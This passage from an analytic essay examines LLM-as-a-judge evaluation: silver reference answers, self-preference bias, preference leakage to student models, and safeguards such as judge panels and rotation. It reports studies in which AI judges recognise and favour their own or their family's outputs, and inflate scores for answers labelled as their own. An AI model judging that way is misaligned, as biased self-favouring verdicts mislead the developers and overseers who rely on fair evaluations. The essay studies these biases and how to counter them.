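Even a little influence on the labels could inflate GPT-4o's agreement with them. Suppose the students had no clear preference on five of the 15 pairs and adopted GPT-4o's order for those. A judge with unrelated tastes would match 2.5 of the five on average. If GPT-4o repeated its earlier preferences 80% of the time, it would match four, raising its Kendall's tau by 0.2 even if its judgment were no better.

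Plain joint ranking presumably used the same judge, so it would get a similar boost, and the boost alone wouldn't explain the gain from silver answers. But the gain would be inflated if silver answers made GPT-4o repeat its own preferences more reliably. This is a concern because making the judge more consistent is one of the main ways silver answers are supposed to help.

The final human ranking put GPT-4o first among the six models, as did MinosEval and AlpacaEval. This agreement doesn't show whether the judge is biased towards GPT-4o. The other models were the older GPT-3.5 and four small open models, so GPT-4o could come first without favouritism, and favouritism couldn't raise it any higher. A better check would be to count the questions on which the judge ranks GPT-4o's answer higher than people do, then repeat the count with an unrelated judge.

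Fan and colleagues ran the complete method with one model, DeepSeek-V2.5, that neither wrote a candidate nor helped with the annotation. Its rho was 3.7 points lower than GPT-4o's, which may be because of GPT-4o's extra roles or because GPT-4o is a better judge. Without a result for DeepSeek's plain joint ranking, we can't tell whether silver answers help when the roles don't overlap.

Some studies rely on model-made labels more openly. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested how generated reference answers for scores 1 to 4 affect judges. It treated GPT-4.1's scores as the gold standard because they correlated best with human scores. This saves a lot of annotation, but a judge that shares GPT-4.1's mistakes will look more accurate than it is.

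### Can one model's judgment support another?

Another objection doesn't depend on bias. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that a model's judgment can't justify another judgment of the same kind. They define the justification for a claim as a chain that leads from observations to the claim through accepted rules of inference. A new step strengthens the chain only if it adds an observation or a rule that someone has validated independently.

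Some researchers use the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a system treats a language model's output as an observation because it arrived through a trusted channel, such as a software tool. They argue that the output is just another claim that needs support, whereas a database query can add an observation.

Silver answers fit this description well. GPT-4o writes a joke and labels it "Excellent", and the next prompt presents the joke as a standard, though nothing has shown that it is excellent. Romanchuk and Bondar add that a stronger model wouldn't solve the problem, because its output would still be a claim rather than an observation.

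Their formal result is narrower than the objection. It applies to systems that treat model outputs and observations as interchangeable, accept tool results as observations whatever their source, and let model outputs affect how much confidence the system assigns to a claim. Romanchuk and Bondar explicitly don't extend the result to every system, and they support it with a logical argument, not measurements. An evaluator can avoid the error by treating silver answers as part of the judging method and never counting them as evidence that a ranking is right.

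Even if a judge's own reference answers add no evidence, they may help it apply what it already knows more consistently. A teacher who drafts sample answers before marking learns nothing new about the subject, but may mark the last essay by the same standard as the first. A judge's own answer can have a similar effect, since Lin and colleagues found that it ties judging more closely to what the judge can answer.

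Suppose joke A is better than joke B by 1 point, but the judge's impression of the difference varies randomly around that value, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge then prefers A 69% of the time. If silver answers halve that standard deviation, the figure rises to 84%.

Now suppose the judge is also biased towards B by 1.5 points, so that B seems better by 0.5 on average. The judge then prefers A 40% of the time without silver answers and only 31% with them. Silver answers make the judge more consistent with or without this bias, but when the bias is present they also make it less accurate.

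Independent human rankings can distinguish these cases, but rerunning the judge can't, because its verdicts become more repeatable in both. Human rankings are also observations in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense, so they provide outside support for a claim such as "this judge agrees with people more often when it sees silver answers." A result on tested questions may still not apply to new ones.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

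*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided early evidence that LLM judges favor their own text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles, including their own. For every pair of models, the two judges' average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 1. The total would be exactly 1 if both judged quality the same way, because a judge's confidence in the two summaries it compares must sum to 1.

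The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, both exceeded 90%. Models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, but the researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

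A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations with human scores. Nine models answered 596 requests and judged all the answers, and three people rated each answer on up to six qualities. The researchers then fitted a model of roughly this form:

judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it is a relative's)

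Here δ is the judge's general leniency and β is how closely it follows the human scores. A positive γ is self-preference, and a positive λ is favouritism towards other models in the same family, usually from the same developer. Suppose δ is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If human raters give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the one by an unrelated model.

In tests by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The self-preference was only about 0.02, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.0, but that is about enough to reverse a close comparison such as GPT-4o against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results may not apply to humour, because the researchers left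 out requests they considered too subjective, such as "Tell me a joke".

Clear criteria don't remove self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether answers met specific requirements that a program could check. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. These mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

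Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference on the instruction-following tests when judges compared answers in pairs than when they scored each answer separately. They suggest that a judge may recognise its own answer more easily when it appears next to another model's. Joint ranking also shows answers together, so it may have the same weakness.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges each ranked eight anonymous answers to medical questions. On average, judges from the same model family as an answer's author ranked it 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. This average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so it doesn't show how much they favour answers from other models in their family.

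### What the author's name does

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference on a creative task without any model-written text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 and repeated the task 30 times. The elements were ready-made sentences, so the selections reflected a model's taste in stories but not its writing style. The same models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 for originality and three other qualities.

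When the selections had no author labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own higher on average. Kimi K2.6 gave its own 1.09 points more, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still varied a lot, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in some of them.

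The researchers then labeled each selection with its supposed source, and half the labels were false. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, while those labeled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. An evaluator should therefore never tell the judge who wrote the candidates or the silver answers.

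Self-preference may disappear here, even though judges favour their own family's text elsewhere, because the text itself carries the preference. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word by word, as text from other families. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that silver answers, which are also text, could carry a preference too.

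### When the judge's tastes reach other models

A judge can favour a model from another family if that model was trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on 30,000 answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. They then had the large models judge contests between the students.

To calculate their leakage score, the researchers take a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, subtract its average win rate under the two teachers, and divide by that average. They do this for both students and take the mean. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, each student averages 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

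The table shows average scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, based on the small model Mistral 7B.

| Link between the judge and the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge wrote them, for the same requests | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge wrote them, for different requests | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
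| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge chose between pairs of answers used for training | 5.2% |
| The student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The effect doesn't occur with every pair of teachers. The score was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where the effect did occur, it tended to be larger on writing and other subjective questions than on mathematics.

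The row on choosing between pairs gives the closest evidence on using a judge's rankings to train the next model. The 5.2% in that row is much smaller than the effect of training on the judge's own answers, but it could still mislead developers who use the same judge to measure progress. The last row suggests that a few examples in a prompt transfer little, but Li and colleagues put the examples in the student's prompt, while silver answers go in the judge's.

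The judges' accuracy at identifying their students' answers was generally near or below chance, yet a small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time. So asking a judge whether it recognises an answer won't reveal the problem. Checking the candidates' training data would be more reliable, but developers often don't disclose it.

Silver answers may also cause favouritism in another way, even if the judge is related to neither the writer nor the candidates. For example, the RefMatch prompt of Shi and colleagues tells the judge to reward similarity to the reference. If GPT-4o wrote the reference, a GPT candidate might win because it has the same tone and layout. The joint-ranking prompt in MinosEval doesn't include this instruction, but a judge could still mistake the style of the Excellent answer for a sign of quality.

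### Agreement among models is weak evidence

An evaluator who can't afford human rankings might check one model judge against several others. This would reveal a quirk of one model, but not a mistake that all of them share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models' agreement with each other to their agreement with people, using answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the same 1,182 answers. The table shows average correlations.

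| Quality rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, which the researchers class as subjective, models agreed with each other about as much as people did. But models agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as two people agreed with each other. On task requirements, which a rater can check, the figure was 88%. Someone who looked only at the agreement among models would have missed most of this difference.

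Shared errors can produce this pattern. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of an answer's true quality, an error that all judges share and an error of its own, all three independent and with equal variance. Two judges' scores then correlate at 0.67 with each other, but each correlates at only 0.58 with true quality. Averaging more judges removes their individual errors, but the correlation with true quality cannot exceed 0.71 because the shared error remains. In the actual data, combining judges also brought the scores closer to the models' common view but not to the human view.

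Comparing the judge with human raters can also mislead. A judge correlates more strongly with the average of several people's ratings than with one person's, because the average is less noisy. On task requirements, comparing a model with the average of three people raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.52. The correlation between two people was 0.47, so using the average would make the models look better than human raters. To avoid this, Mukherjee and colleagues compared both the judge and one person with the average of the other two.

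When judges are shown silver answers, a rise in agreement among them proves little. If five judges see the same Excellent reference joke, they may start to agree because they all reward jokes that resemble it.

### The experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether silver answers favour responses from the writer's own model family, researchers would have to vary the families of the writer, the judge and the candidates independently. No published study appears to have done this. Fan and colleagues always changed the writer and the judge together.

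The study by Awuni and colleagues comes closest. It crossed judges and candidates from four open model families, with 194 requests and 9,312 pairwise judgments. No model judged its own answers. The study also shows why the choice of comparison matters:

| Family | Wins from its own judge | Average wins that judge gave other families | Average wins it got from other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
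| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

The figures are shares of comparisons won, with ties counted as half. The Qwen judge gave its own family 0.160 more than it gave the others, while the Yi judge gave its own family 0.004 less. These gaps reflect answer quality as well as bias, because Qwen's answers were stronger. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers controls for quality, and both families then get 0.076 more from their own judge than from the others. Across all four families, this favouritism averaged 0.067.

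The same comparison can measure favour towards the writer's relatives. Let W(w, j, c) be the share of comparisons that a candidate from family c wins when a judge from family j uses silver answers from family w. For family f and an unrelated judge j, the writer's effect is

favour(f, j) = W(f, j, f) − average of W(w, j, f) over writers w unrelated to f and j

For example, suppose a Claude judge gives GPT jokes 64% of the wins when GPT wrote the silver answers, and 60% when Gemini or Llama wrote them. GPT jokes gain 4 percentage points from the GPT silver answers, and the judge's preference for its own family can't explain the gain. Averaging over several unrelated judges gives an estimate of this effect for each family. Repeating the calculation with a judge from the same family as the silver answers' writer would show whether the effect is larger.

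This measure can show a preference for GPT's jokes even when the judge is unbiased. If GPT writes better silver answers than the other families, those answers may make the judge more accurate, so that it correctly gives GPT's stronger jokes more wins. The researchers should repeat the analysis on pairs that people rated as equally good. Greater accuracy can't systematically favour one side of those pairs, so any remaining preference for GPT's jokes would point to bias.

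The experiment would be affordable. Four families give 16 combinations of writer and judge, plus four conditions in which each judge ranks without silver answers. With 200 creative requests and each list of candidates shown in two orders, the experiment would need 8,000 rankings and 800 calls to write the silver answers. Several people would also have to rank the candidates for each request before seeing any model's ranking. As in the study by Awuni and colleagues, each family's candidate should come from a different model than its judge.

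### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The simplest precaution is to choose a writer and a judge from model families that have no candidate in the ranking. If that isn't possible, an evaluator can use several judges and leave out the one related to each candidate. In *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models develop research ideas, three judges rated their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. But Gemma still came second when only an unrelated judge scored it, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last. Favouritism doesn't always change the order, and leaving out the related judge is a simple way to check whether it has.

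A panel of judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Pombal and colleagues found this when they took a majority vote among judges from five model families. The vote was also at least as accurate as each judge alone. Much of the benefit came from including good judges, and less from the variety of families. A panel can also be unfair to a candidate if no judge comes from its model family, since every other candidate gets one vote from a judge biased toward it.

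Using every judge on every answer is expensive. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) rotate the judges so that each handles an equal share of the work. They ranked five models on a general benchmark, using five judgments per question for each model. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials when one randomly chosen judge graded everything, and in 20% with rotation. They compared the results with the panel's average, not with human rankings, so errors shared by the whole panel remain. With only one request and six jokes, an evaluator would have to rank the same jokes with each judge in turn.

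An evaluator with some human ratings can estimate how much a judge overscores its own answers and subtract that amount, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend. This works for pointwise scores, but joint ranking produces no scores to correct. The estimate also has to come from similar questions, because self-preference varied between tasks and between the qualities being rated.

Li and colleagues compared several ways to reduce GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its output, such as Vicuna. They used pairs of answers that people had judged, with one answer in each pair coming from such a model. GPT-4's mistakes favoured these models' answers over the others by 17.8 points. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, and reasoning step by step reduced it to 15.6. A debiasing prompt raised it slightly, to 18.3.

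Rewriting the answers to hide their style gave mixed results. In that test, paraphrasing raised the bias slightly, to 18.7. In a different test, on students of GPT and Gemini, having another model remove stylistic features lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewriting is also risky for creative work, where style may be part of an answer's quality. An evaluator could rewrite only the silver answers, if someone checks that a Poor joke hasn't become a good one.

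A gold reference may limit favouritism by leaving less to the judge's preferences. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) used both a GPT judge and a Claude judge to compare answers with gold ones. The Claude-based system's answers led by 12.2 points under the Claude judge and by more under the GPT judge, so the GPT judge showed no sign of favouring its own family. The check covered only 58 questions about business projects, and these questions have answers that depend on recorded facts, so it is weak evidence about grading jokes.
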